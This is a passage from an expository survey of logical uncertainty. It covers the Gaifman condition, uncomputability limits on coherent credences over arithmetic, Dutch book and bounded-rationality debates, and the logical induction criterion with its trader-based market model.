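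Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) introduced a condition that closes this gap. It requires the credence in "some number has the property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credences in "some number up to n has the property". Taking negations gives the equivalent rule for "every number has the property". In the example, the finite claims all have credence 1, so the consistency of PA must also get credence 1.

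The Gaifman condition is natural if the numbers are just 0, S0, SS0 and so on. PA's axioms do not guarantee this, because they also hold in structures with extra objects that come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, an extra object "codes" a proof of 0 = 1. A coherent function can spread its credence over such structures. Mercier and colleagues prove that the Gaifman condition follows from the other rules of probability if one considers only structures whose objects all have names, as the ordinary numbers do. Anyone who takes the natural numbers as fixed has therefore accepted the condition.

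### How the credences collapse into truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that, in pure arithmetic, a coherent function that satisfies the Gaifman condition must give 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. They prove this first for simple sentences and then for more complex ones.

**Bounded sentences.** PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so their credences are already 1 and 0.

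A sentence with one unbounded "some" has the form "some number has φ", where a finite check decides whether a given number has φ. If the sentence is true, PA proves it, so its credence is 1. If it is false, "some number up to n has φ" is a false bounded sentence for every n. These bounded sentences all get credence 0, so by the Gaifman condition the original sentence does too.

A sentence with one unbounded "every" has the form "every number has φ", which is the negation of "some number fails φ". The credence in "some number fails φ" already matches its truth value, so the credence in the negation does too.

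The same argument extends to sentences with more alternations of "some" and "every". Suppose credences match truth for every sentence with up to m alternations, and let φ be a formula with m alternations that starts with "every". The credence in "some number has φ" is the limit of the credences in "some number up to n has φ" as n grows. If some number k has φ, these credences are 1 once n reaches k, so the limit is 1. If no number has φ, each finite claim is a disjunction of false sentences with credence 0, so these credences and their limit are 0. Negation again covers sentences that start with "every".

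Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with finitely many such alternations, so the argument covers the whole language. For instance, "There are infinitely many twin primes" means that for every number there is a larger number that begins a pair of twin primes. The Gaifman condition requires this sentence to have credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if PA can neither prove nor refute it.

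Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the numbers that code true sentences, which shows how far beyond computation such credences lie. Suppose True(x) were such a formula. Let N(x) be the formula "x codes a formula which, when applied to its own code, gives a sentence that is not True", and apply N to its own code. The resulting sentence is true if and only if True does not hold of its code, and so if and only if it is false, which is a contradiction.

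If a formula of arithmetic defined credences that satisfy the Gaifman condition, then "the credence in x is above 1/2" would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So the credences lie above every finite level of the scale of uncomputability. The halting oracle is the first level. A second-level oracle determines whether any given program with a halting oracle halts, and each higher level does the same for programs with an oracle from the level below. An oracle of level m can decide sentences with m alternating layers of "some" and "every", but arithmetic has sentences with any number of layers, so no finite level is enough for all of them.

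### Keeping the condition and measuring only empirical credences

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accept the collapse and allow uncertainty only about empirical facts. They add a few empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate that holds of k when the kth toss of a coin lands heads. Arithmetic is the same in all their possible worlds, so every arithmetical truth gets probability 1. They point out that, as a result, no formula can define such a probability function over the whole language.

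Gaifman and Snir measure the complexity of a probability function only on elementary sentences, like "toss 3 lands heads and toss 8 lands tails". The Gaifman condition ensures that these values determine all the others. By this measure, the probability function for a fair coin is computable, since any particular outcome of n tosses gets 2⁻ⁿ. Credences in sentences that cover infinitely many cases can be harder to compute. Gaifman and Snir prove that if the elementary values are computable, an oracle of level m is enough to compute the credences in sentences with m alternating layers of "some" and "every", and no lower level is enough.

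Even with this generous measure, simple functions fail to predict some patterns. For any computable probability function, Gaifman and Snir construct a computable sequence of heads and tails in which the next toss never gets a credence above 0.51, however many tosses have followed the sequence so far. The idea, which they credit to Putnam, is to choose for each toss the side to which the function gives the lower credence, given the earlier tosses. Since the function can only be approximated, the chosen side may get slightly more than 1/2, but the construction can always keep it at or below 0.51. The credence that the whole sequence continues for ever is therefore 0, and no finite run of evidence can raise it.

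Gaifman and Snir call a function dogmatic to the extent that it gives credence 0 to sentences that could be true. They show that more complex functions can be less dogmatic. For each level of complexity, they construct a function one level up that gives positive credence to every sentence that gets positive credence from at least one function on the lower level. But every definable function is still somewhat dogmatic, because it gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that toss k lands heads exactly when k codes a true sentence of arithmetic. If it gave this hypothesis positive credence, a sentence A would be true exactly when the hypothesis, together with heads on the toss numbered by A's code, had positive credence. That would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which is impossible.

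Mercier and colleagues object that measuring only elementary sentences removes the reason for including arithmetic, because these sentences contain nothing arithmetical except names of numbers. The objection is fair if the aim is to model uncertainty about mathematics, since Gaifman and Snir's reasoner knows all arithmetical truths from the start. It is less convincing as a complaint about expressive power. Gaifman and Snir's language can express the hypothesis that a sequence of tosses is computable, or that it is random in a precise sense, and each has a definite credence at some finite level.

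### Learning general claims from instances

The Gaifman condition has the advantage of letting evidence establish a general claim. Suppose "every raven is black" starts with a positive credence. After n black ravens, its credence is P(every raven is black) divided by P(the first n ravens are black). By the Gaifman condition, the denominator approaches the numerator as n grows, so the credence approaches 1. Without the condition, the denominator can level off above the numerator, which keeps the credence below 1 however many black ravens turn up.

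Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend the Gaifman condition to higher-order logic, whose variables can stand for functions as well as objects. They also want every sentence that could be true to have positive credence, since no evidence can raise a credence of 0. They prove that the two demands conflict if "could be true" means true in some structure. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some structures where PA's axioms hold, but the Gaifman condition gives it credence 0. If "could be true" instead means true in some structure that the Gaifman condition allows, Hutter and colleagues prove that probability functions meeting both demands exist and that these functions learn general claims in the limit.

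Coherent credences can exist even when no program can compute them. In a July 2013 message to Hutter, Demski objected that no program can even approximate the Gaifman condition, so it seemed useless for uncertainty about mathematics (Demski 2013, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*). Demski added that Will Sawin had proved that much weaker versions also lead to bad results.

Sawin's theorem concerns two simple types of sentence. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some finite check, as "p never halts" does. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes a finite check, as "p halts on every input" does. One seemingly reasonable requirement is that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true Π₁ sentence should become certain of it in the limit. According to the abstract of Sawin and Demski's paper, reproduced in the Machine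 Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), this requirement "plus some plausible coherence properties" implies that some short true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. A comment on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* gives a sharper version, in which any coherent, approximable distribution that gives 1 to all true Π₁ sentences gives 0 to some true Π₂ sentence.

Because every true Π₁ sentence gets credence 1, every false Π₂ sentence gets 0. A false Π₂ sentence has a counterexample, some x for which no y works, and "no y works for this x" is a true Π₁ sentence. Suppose every true Π₂ sentence got a positive credence. A program with a halting oracle could then decide whether any Π₂ sentence is true. It would look for a counterexample while computing the credence more and more precisely, and stop when it found a counterexample or established that the credence was above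 0. But "this program with a halting oracle never halts" can be written as a Π₂ sentence, and no program with a halting oracle can decide all such sentences, so some true Π₂ sentence must get credence 0.

An even stronger conclusion holds for fully coherent credences that converge on every sentence, because no limit-computable function of this kind can give 1 to all true Π₁ sentences. With a halting oracle, the program d can compute a limit-computable credence in "d prints 1" and print whatever that credence does not favour. If the function gave 1 to all true Π₁ sentences, it would give 1 to every "never halts" answer from the oracle, and PA proves the rest of d's run. Its credence in "d prints 1" would then have to match what d prints, which is impossible because d prints the opposite. So every limit-computable coherent function gives less than 1 to some true sentence saying that a program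 runs for ever. A second-level oracle is enough to avoid this, because it can carry out the Lindenbaum construction with all true Π₁ sentences as extra axioms.

Gaifman and Snir's hypothesis about tosses that encode truth also gets credence 0. Commenters on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* asked whether Sawin's theorem was a special case of that result. One of them replied that it probably wasn't, because Gaifman and Snir's functions assign credence 1 to every arithmetical truth and so cannot be approximable.

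### Whether a limit is any use

Mercier and colleagues doubt that limit-computable credences have any practical value, because a guess gives no indication of how close it is to the limit. They write that "a miss here is as good as a mile" and consider such a function as useless as one that no formula can define. They anticipate the objection that scientists often trust methods guaranteed to work only in the long run. They reply that statistical theory also indicates how fast a method's errors shrink as the sample grows, and that nothing similar is available for guesses at a credence.

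They are right that no procedure can supply such a rate, because a computable bound on how fast the guesses converge would make the credences computable. But their contrast with statistics is weaker for rich languages. Gaifman and Snir prove that two people whose starting credences are not dogmatic towards each other will, with probability 1, come to agree as evidence accumulates. They also note that nobody can say how long this takes without further assumptions. In such languages, learning from observations may also have no known rate, even if the starting credences are computable.

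In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) also find convergence insufficient, but they respond by imposing further requirements on the guesses. They call convergence to a coherent limit "a fairly weak constraint" on beliefs at any finite time. Replacing the first trillion guesses for every sentence with random numbers would not change the limit.

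One example is the first digit of a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s, which nobody is ever likely to compute. In many mathematical sequences, including the powers of 3, about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1, so 0.301 seems a reasonable credence that this one does. If credences are coherent in the limit, this one must end up at 0 or 1, because the computation would eventually finish, but it can take any value before then. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues construct an algorithm whose credences approach the right frequency across a sequence of such sentences, though they don't try to make it coherent in the limit.

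Mercier and colleagues go too far in treating limit-computable credences as no better than undefinable ones, since a program can produce guesses that converge to the first kind but not to the second. However, a reasoner only ever has the guesses, so any assurance about their quality must come from conditions on the guesses themselves.

The table lists the demands on credences over arithmetic in order of the computing power they require, followed by Gaifman and Snir's narrower measures.

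| Demand on the credences | Computing power required |
|---|---|
| Coherent on bounded sentences only | An ordinary program |
| Coherent on all sentences | Enough to compute some completion of PA, which can be less than a halting oracle |
| Coherent, with credence 1 only for theorems | Exactly a halting oracle |
| Coherent, with credence 1 for every true Π₁ sentence | More than a halting oracle; a second-level oracle is enough |
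| Coherent, with the Gaifman condition | More than an oracle of any finite level |
| Gaifman and Snir's functions, on elementary empirical sentences only | An ordinary program in simple cases, such as a fair coin |
| The same simple functions, on sentences with m alternating layers of "some" and "every" | An oracle of level m |

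## Which demand on rational belief to give up

No credence function can be coherent, computable and defined on every sentence of arithmetic, so one of these demands must be given up. Giving up computability leaves an ideal that no machine can meet. Restricting the language preserves coherence and computability, but the reasoner can then no longer be uncertain about mathematics. Weakening coherence requires an answer to the betting argument, which is the main argument for coherence.

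### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that incoherent credences commit a person to bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker can sell this person two bets at 59 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The buyer pays $1.18, gets back $1 and loses 18 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

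Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the argument in a form that comes down to four premises:

1. Someone with credence p in a sentence should be willing to pay any amount below p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true.
2. If a person's credences recommend each bet in a set, they recommend the whole set.
3. It is irrational to accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world.
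4. The possible worlds are exactly the logically possible ones.

De Finetti proved that credences over any finite set of sentences avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values that the possible worlds assign to those sentences. These averages are the functions that obey the laws of probability if the worlds are the logically possible ones, and they are the coherent credences that no program can compute if the worlds are those in which PA's axioms hold.

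Critics have attacked the first two premises on grounds unrelated to logic. A cautious person may refuse a bet at a fair price, and someone who has already bought the bet on rain has a good reason not to buy the bet against it. James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument avoids both objections by leaving out money. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, so they are more accurate in either case. But this argument also compares credences across all possible worlds, so it needs a premise about which worlds count as possible.

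### The bookmaker has to run the program

In the rain example, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing only the reasoner's two credences. Knowing the credences is not enough for the program q, which runs for a thousand years and then prints a digit, because the reasoner's credences of 0.1 in each digit add up to 1.

Suppose q will print 3. A bookmaker who sells a $1 bet on "q prints 7" for 9 cents makes 9 cents in every world where PA's axioms hold. But if q will print 7, the same sale loses 91 cents in every such world, and the bookmaker should buy the bet instead. To know which side to take, the bookmaker must first run q or find a shortcut to its output. This is like seeing how a coin landed before betting on it, and losing money to someone who has done that is not a sign of irrationality.

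A defender of coherence can fairly reply that the bookmaker only illustrates the point, and that credences are defective if they recommend bets that lose in every possible world, whether or not anyone can identify those bets. But this reply depends entirely on the premise that worlds where q prints the wrong digit don't count as possible.

The need to run the program protects a reasoner only from bookmakers who lack the time to run it. If a program computes credences that are incoherent over PA, another program can always find a Dutch book against them by searching PA's proofs for one that shows some finite set of bets is bound to lose. Sometimes the search is short. For the sentence "d prints 1", where d is a program that does the opposite of what the reasoner forecasts for it, the bookmaker only has to run d. So we can't reasonably require a computable reasoner to be safe from every bookmaker,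 and the theory of logical induction requires safety only from those with efficient strategies.

### Savage's bet on a digit of π

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, raised a related difficulty in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Suppose the prize for naming the digit correctly is $10. A guess wins one time in ten, so it is worth $1, while knowing the digit is worth $10. It therefore makes sense to pay up to $9 for the computation. A coherent credence function cannot represent this reasoning, because it already assigns credence 1 to the correct digit, which makes the computation worth nothing. The theory demands too much of the person, who also can't use it to decide when to stop and think.

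Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, interpret Savage's challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from thinking or computing alone. The proposals below all try to allow for this kind of learning.

### Coherence with what the agent has worked out

Ian Hacking, also in 1967, answered by changing the premise about possible worlds. He proposed counting any world the agent has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible, and called such worlds personally possible.

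Pettigrew defends the change by comparing it with other choices of worlds. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, even one that was merely unlucky. Counting only worlds that respect every true identity would also be harsh. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, but someone who has never learned this isn't irrational for betting as if they were two. In both cases the person does as well as possible from a limited point of view, and Pettigrew sees no reason to treat ignorance of logic differently. But if a bet loses in every world the agent has left open, the agent already has everything needed to see that it will lose.

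The resulting norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, requires credences to be a weighted average over the personally possible worlds. Suppose an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the agent hasn't noticed this. All eight combinations of truth values are then personally possible, so any three credences are permitted, including a lower credence in C than in A. Once the agent notices that C is "A or B", four of the eight worlds are ruled out, and the credence in C must be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. If the agent later works out that A and B are incompatible, another world is ruled out, and the credence in C must equal the sum, as the ordinary law of addition requires.

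In some of these steps, the agent rules out worlds without learning a sentence it already had a credence in, and Pettigrew extends the usual updating rule to cover this. For example, suppose the agent knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The only weights that produce these credences are 2/12 for "both true", 1/12 for "only A", 6/12 for "only B" and 3/12 for "neither". If the agent then works out from a truth table that A and B can't both be true, it removes the first world and rescales the other weights to add up to 1. Its new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. An agent that plans to update in any other way is open to a Dutch book made up of bets offered before and after the update.

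This solves the problem with q. Before the run, the agent has ten open worlds, one for each digit, and may give each a weight of 0.1. After the run, only one world remains open.

An agent who never reasons never rules anything out, so the norm might seem to excuse laziness. Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking had anticipated, uses a theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967. By this theorem, free information never lowers the value a person can expect from a later decision, and raises it if the information might change the decision. Information that isn't free is worth acquiring if the expected gain exceeds the money or effort it takes. In the bet on π, this gives the $9 limit. A first-year student needs far more effort than a logic teacher to derive a simple tautology, so by the same rule the teacher is open to criticism for doubting it, while the student may not be.

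Pettigrew concludes that an agent whose reasoning takes no time or resources should still be logically omniscient. No program could be logically omniscient about arithmetic, even if its steps took none.

The norm gives no guidance on credences before the reasoning is done. For an uncomputed digit of π, it permits a credence of 0.1 in each possible value, but it equally permits a credence of 0.99 that the digit is 7, chosen for no reason. Most people would say that 0.99 is a bad credence here, and nothing in Personal Probabilism explains why. Pettigrew takes the results of reasoning as given and explains how to respond to them, but leaves open how to model the reasoning itself.

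### How impossible the worlds may be

A personally possible world can be one where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. Philosophers disagree about what such a world would be, but Pettigrew needs only that each world makes each relevant sentence true or false, so a list of those sentences, each marked "true" or "false", is enough.

The harder problem is which lists to allow as worlds. If any list counts, a reasoner can be certain of A and of "if A then B" while giving B a credence of 0, which looks more like an absence of reasoning than limited reasoning. The natural repair is to admit only worlds that obey simple rules, such as the step from A and "if A then B" to B, but this brings back logical omniscience. A long proof consists of many simple steps, so a world that contains the axioms and obeys every simple rule contains every theorem.

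Letting the set of worlds shrink over time avoids the dilemma. Every open world has to respect the inferences the agent has carried out, but it can break the same rules of inference where the agent hasn't yet applied them. But coherence then depends partly on the agent's history, so two agents who accept the same axioms can be subject to different requirements.

### Learning that one claim implies another

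Daniel Garber became interested in logical ignorance through a puzzle about science. In 1915 Einstein supported a new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for over half a century. Clark Glymour pointed out that such support looks impossible on the Bayesian account. If the evidence E already has credence 1, the credence in a hypothesis H given E is the same as the credence in H, so E can't support H.

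Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argues that Einstein became more confident in general relativity because he discovered that it implied Mercury's orbit. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, because they would see everything a hypothesis implied as soon as they considered it. Garber also finds it absurd that a Bayesian may be ignorant of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress but must know the smallest prime above one million.

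Garber therefore treats "H implies E" as a sentence to be learned like any other, with a credence that can start below 1. Suppose E is certain and the reasoner's credences are as follows:

| | "H implies E" is true | "H implies E" is false |
|---|---|---|
| **H is true** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **H is false** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The credence in H starts at 0.3. When the reasoner learns that H implies E, only the left column remains, and the credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The reasoner still has to respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but a program can check that logic, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

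This result depends on the numbers in the table, however. If the left column had been 0.1 and 0.4, with 0.2 and 0.3 on the right, H would have started at the same 0.3 and fallen to 0.2. Garber's approach shows that old evidence can raise confidence in a theory, but not that it should. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) argues that the approach has serious internal difficulties and cannot solve Glymour's problem at all. Even if Howson is right, Savage's bet is still a reason to want an account of logical learning, because it involves neither a theory nor old evidence.

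Good had earlier proposed a looser view, on which a reasoner's probabilities may change through thought alone. A chess player's estimate of who is winning, for example, changes during analysis even though the position stays the same. Garber objects that this view no longer requires coherence at any particular time and makes it a distant goal, so the theorems of probability apply only when inquiry is over. It also gives little guidance on how to change one's mind. A reasoner who learns that H implies E has to give E credence 1 conditional on H and then restore coherence as far as possible. In the case of Mercury, E was already certain, so the rule requires no change.

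### Measuring incoherence

If a limited reasoner is bound to be incoherent, it would help to know how incoherent it is. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide the loss that a gambler can force by the size of the bets, because otherwise a person would count as more incoherent just for betting larger sums. They compare several measures of size, and a simple one is the total stake. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each and lose 20 cents overall. Dividing that loss by the $2 total stake gives a rate of 0.1.

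The same three statisticians proposed in 2012 that these rates could guide a person's uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A digit of π has only one possible value, so with the total stake as the measure of size, the rate is the largest gap between a credence and the truth. Giving 0.1 to each digit has a rate of 0.9, because the true digit should get 1. If calculation narrows the options to two and each gets 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5, and it reaches 0 when the calculation is complete. Unlike Good's proposal, this gives a definite meaning to the idea that thinking makes a person less incoherent.

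The total-stake rate is a poor guide, though, to what to believe before the calculation. A person who gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.5 has a rate of 0.5, which is better than the 0.9 for equal credences of 0.1. Yet the credences of 0.5 add up to 5, so anyone can exploit them without knowing a single digit of π. A useful measure would have to distinguish losses that anyone can see from losses that only a long computation reveals. In general, a reasoner also can't calculate its own rate, because that requires the answers it is uncertain about.

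### Keeping coherence and restricting the events

Computable Bayesianism keeps the laws of probability and requires a program to compute the credences, but it restricts what the credences are about. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, consider an agent who watches an endless stream of 0s and 1s. A single program computes the agent's credence that the stream begins with any given finite string. The empty string has credence 1, and the credence in each string equals the sum of the credences in its two one-digit extensions. Every finite string has positive credence, so the agent treats no finite run of data as impossible.

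Credences in finite strings determine a probability for every event that ordinary probability theory deals with, including infinite ones, but a program cannot necessarily compute all of these probabilities. The table gives the credences of an agent who is certain that the data come from a fair coin.

| Sentence | Credence | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses 3 and 8 land heads | 1/4 | Compute it |
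| At least 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads | About 0.028 | Compute it |
| Some toss lands heads | 1 | Compute it |
| The tosses spell out a program that halts | Ω | Produce lower bounds only |
| Toss 1 lands heads and program p halts | 1/2 or 0 | No single program computes it for every p |
| Program p halts | 1 or 0 | No single program computes it for every p |

A sentence's probability is always computable if the sentence depends on a known, finite number of observations. If it depends on infinitely many, its probability may or may not be computable. In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, the probability that some toss lands heads is computable, but the probability that the tosses spell out a program that halts is Ω, which is uncomputable.

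Purely mathematical sentences are at the bottom of the table because the data have no bearing on them. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" holds for every stream or for none, so the agent's credence is 1 or 0, which doesn't help Savage's bettor. The agent can be uncertain about the digit if it treats the display of a machine that computes π as another stream of data and gives each possible digit a credence of 0.1, but then its credences don't depend on the definition of π. If the agent does the same for every sentence of arithmetic, the limit on computable distributions applies, and the outcomes consistent with PA get a total probability of 0.

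Mercier and colleagues note that if the language allows only a fixed number of alternations of "some" and "every", a formula can define credences that match the truth. But a program can compute these credences only if the language is restricted further, to bounded sentences.

Within its limits, the approach has produced results that the classical theory lacks. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026), Lopez-Wild proves that computable credences over a wide class of event spaces must be countably additive. A lottery over all the natural numbers violates countable additivity, the infinite form of the addition rule, if each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. Suppose a program could compute the probability of any set of tickets by checking numbers one at a time for membership in the set. Given the set of all numbers, it would have to output a value close to 1 after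 finitely many checks. It would output the same value for the finite set containing just the numbers it checked, although that set has probability 0. So no program can compute these credences. Lopez-Wild concludes that countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected as a requirement, is the right norm for bounded agents.

Another question is whether an agent's credences are guaranteed to be computable to begin with. Classical theorems start from judgments of the form "A is at least as likely as B" and show that a matching probability function exists. *Computable Qualitative Probability* points out that this leaves open whether an algorithm can compute the function's values from the comparisons. When the comparisons include sequences of fair coin tosses, a simple method works. The agent compares A with heads on one toss, then, depending on the answer, with an event of probability 1/4 or 3/4.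 Each further comparison halves the range in which A's probability can lie.

Computability also sharpens an old result about learning. Bayesian reasoners are certain that their credences will converge to the truth as data come in. Sceptics reply that this certainty ignores a set of data streams to which the reasoner assigns probability 0, and on which convergence may fail. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, answer that for computable credences, convergence is guaranteed on exactly the algorithmically random streams, which pass every test of typicality that an algorithm can specify. The exceptions are therefore no longer arbitrary, but they still include some ordinary streams, such as the computable sequence of tosses that Gaifman and Snir construct to defeat a given probability function. That sequence is an exception because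 a computable sequence with probability 0 is never random.

### Whether an unreachable ideal can be a norm

The remaining option is to keep the demand for full coherence over arithmetic and accept that nobody can meet it. Jennifer Carr defended such unattainable ideals in 2022, and David Thorstad replied in defence of bounded rationality in 2024. Lopez-Wild describes the dispute and looks for a position between theirs.

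Carr argues that standards tailored to limited agents have no principled basis. Defenders of these standards usually excuse a person for having a small memory or thinking slowly, but not for implicit bias or relying on bad heuristics. All of these are limitations of real minds, and according to Carr, only convention determines which of them lower the standard. A theory of perfectly rational belief doesn't have to make this distinction.

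Thorstad holds that the limits that bear on rationality are those of an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time. The size of a person's working memory is part of the architecture, but the beliefs currently held in it are not. This respects the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible. Thorstad accepts that what is rational then varies with an agent's abilities and the time and effort needed to use them.

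Lopez-Wild thinks that this variation gives up too much generality, but also finds the pure ideal unhelpful. If everyone who breaks the laws of probability is equally irrational, the theory can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who consults horoscopes. Measures of incoherence were designed to address this problem, but they don't work well for mathematics. Lopez-Wild proposes a middle position in which computability is the only limit, and it is the same limit for people, computers and, in Lopez-Wild's example, a dog. Agents have no obligation to satisfy a norm that no program can satisfy, although they do nothing wrong by trying.

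This argument releases agents from coherence over all of arithmetic. But it doesn't excuse uncertainty about any individual theorem of PA, because some program can prove each one. Lopez-Wild's standard ignores time and memory, so it doesn't justify Savage's bettor in being unsure of a digit that a program could eventually compute. Justifying that uncertainty requires an appeal to limits on time and memory. Thorstad and Pettigrew rely on limits of this kind, which vary between agents.

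Carr's ideal is still useful to such an agent because it determines what the credence in "q prints 7" must become once q has finished. Until then, it gives the agent no reason to prefer a credence of 0.1 to one of 0.99. The agent also cannot simply aim to get closer to the ideal, because in general it cannot tell how far away it is. To guide the agent, a norm would have to be one that the agent's credences can meet while q is still running.

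## Logical induction: computable credences that become coherent in the limit

No program can have coherent credences over arithmetic, but a program can revise its credences every day as it finds more proofs. Logical induction is a standard for such revisions. It treats each day's credences as prices at which the program must buy and sell bets, and it requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the program while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard, and that the credences of any program that does so become coherent in the limit and reflect many patterns long before the program finds the relevant proofs.

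### A forerunner

Coherence in the limit allows arbitrary credences in a sentence until its proof turns up. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues strengthened the condition by applying it to whole sequences of sentences. A sequence A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is efficiently computable if a program can write down Aₙ in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Only the writing has to be quick, and the proofs can be enormously long. If Pₙ(A) is the credence in A on day n, an algorithm is inductively coherent when it meets three conditions:

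1. The credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
2. Pₙ(Aₙ) converges for every efficiently computable sequence in which PA proves that each sentence implies the next.
3. Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1 for any three efficiently computable sequences such that, for every n, PA proves that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true.

If every Aₙ is a theorem and every Bₙ and Cₙ is a contradiction, the third condition makes the credence in Aₙ on day n approach 1, however long the proofs are. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is efficiently computable, so the conditions also imply ordinary coherence in the limit.

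An algorithm in the same paper meets these conditions. It draws programs at random, reads their outputs as lists of claims, and accepts each list unless a bounded search finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. But, as the paper acknowledges, nothing in the definition leads to a credence of 1/10 for each possible value of an unpredictable digit of π. Logical inductors satisfy all three conditions and also give this credence.

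### Prices, theorems and open worlds

Each day, a program gives every sentence a fraction from 0 to 1 as its price. A price of 0.75 represents a credence of 0.75, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares in the sentence at 75 cents each. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Evidence comes from a deductive process, a program that outputs a longer finite list of sentences each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues picture this as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

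Most bets are unsettled on any given day, so the theory needs a way to value them. A world labels every sentence "true" or "false", respecting the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It is open on day n if it labels every sentence published by then "true". An open world can contain false arithmetic that nobody has refuted yet, much like Hacking's personally possible worlds. As more sentences are published, more worlds close, and the ones that stay open for ever are exactly the completions of PA.

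Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A buyer spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each. Once the process publishes "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 in every open world. The buyer has made at least $5, although neither bet will ever be settled.

### Traders and the criterion

A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day n, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices through day n and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The trader can buy or sell fractions of shares, and it can sell shares it does not own. It need not estimate which sentences are true. For instance, it could buy whichever of A and "not not A" is cheaper and sell the other.

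The formula has to be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the order. A daily version of the program d from the impossibility proof shows why. The program dₙ computes the price on day n of the sentence "dₙ prints 1", then prints 1 if that price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would trade at every price and always be right. A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, say between 49 and 51 cents, so at some price in between it does nothing.

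The trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and its proof appears on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most $10 before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day for ever. This trader exploits the market, so the prices fail the criterion. The Dutch book argument rules out any guaranteed loss, whereas this criterion rules out only unlimited losses that an efficient strategy can bring about.

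### A trader that buys theorems below 90 cents

Let q be a slow program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and let Aₙ be the sentence "q prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n". PA can prove each Aₙ by tracing q's run on input n, even if it cannot prove that q prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Suppose the proof of Aₙ appears on day 10n.

On day n our trader looks at the price of Aₙ. It buys one share at 85 cents or less, none at 90 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. It never holds more than one unproved share in total. If the price is 80 cents every time, its record looks like this:

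| Day | Purchase | Proof appears | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ | Day 10 | $0.20 |
| 10 | A₁₀ | Day 100 | $0.40 |
| 100 | A₁₀₀ | Day 1,000 | $0.60 |
| 1,000 | A₁₀₀₀ | Day 10,000 | $0.80 |

The trader's net worth is never lower than −80 cents, its value on day 1 in the worlds where A₁ is false. Its profits have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. It would still do so if longer proofs spaced its purchases further apart, or if it had little time to look for proofs and found them late, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

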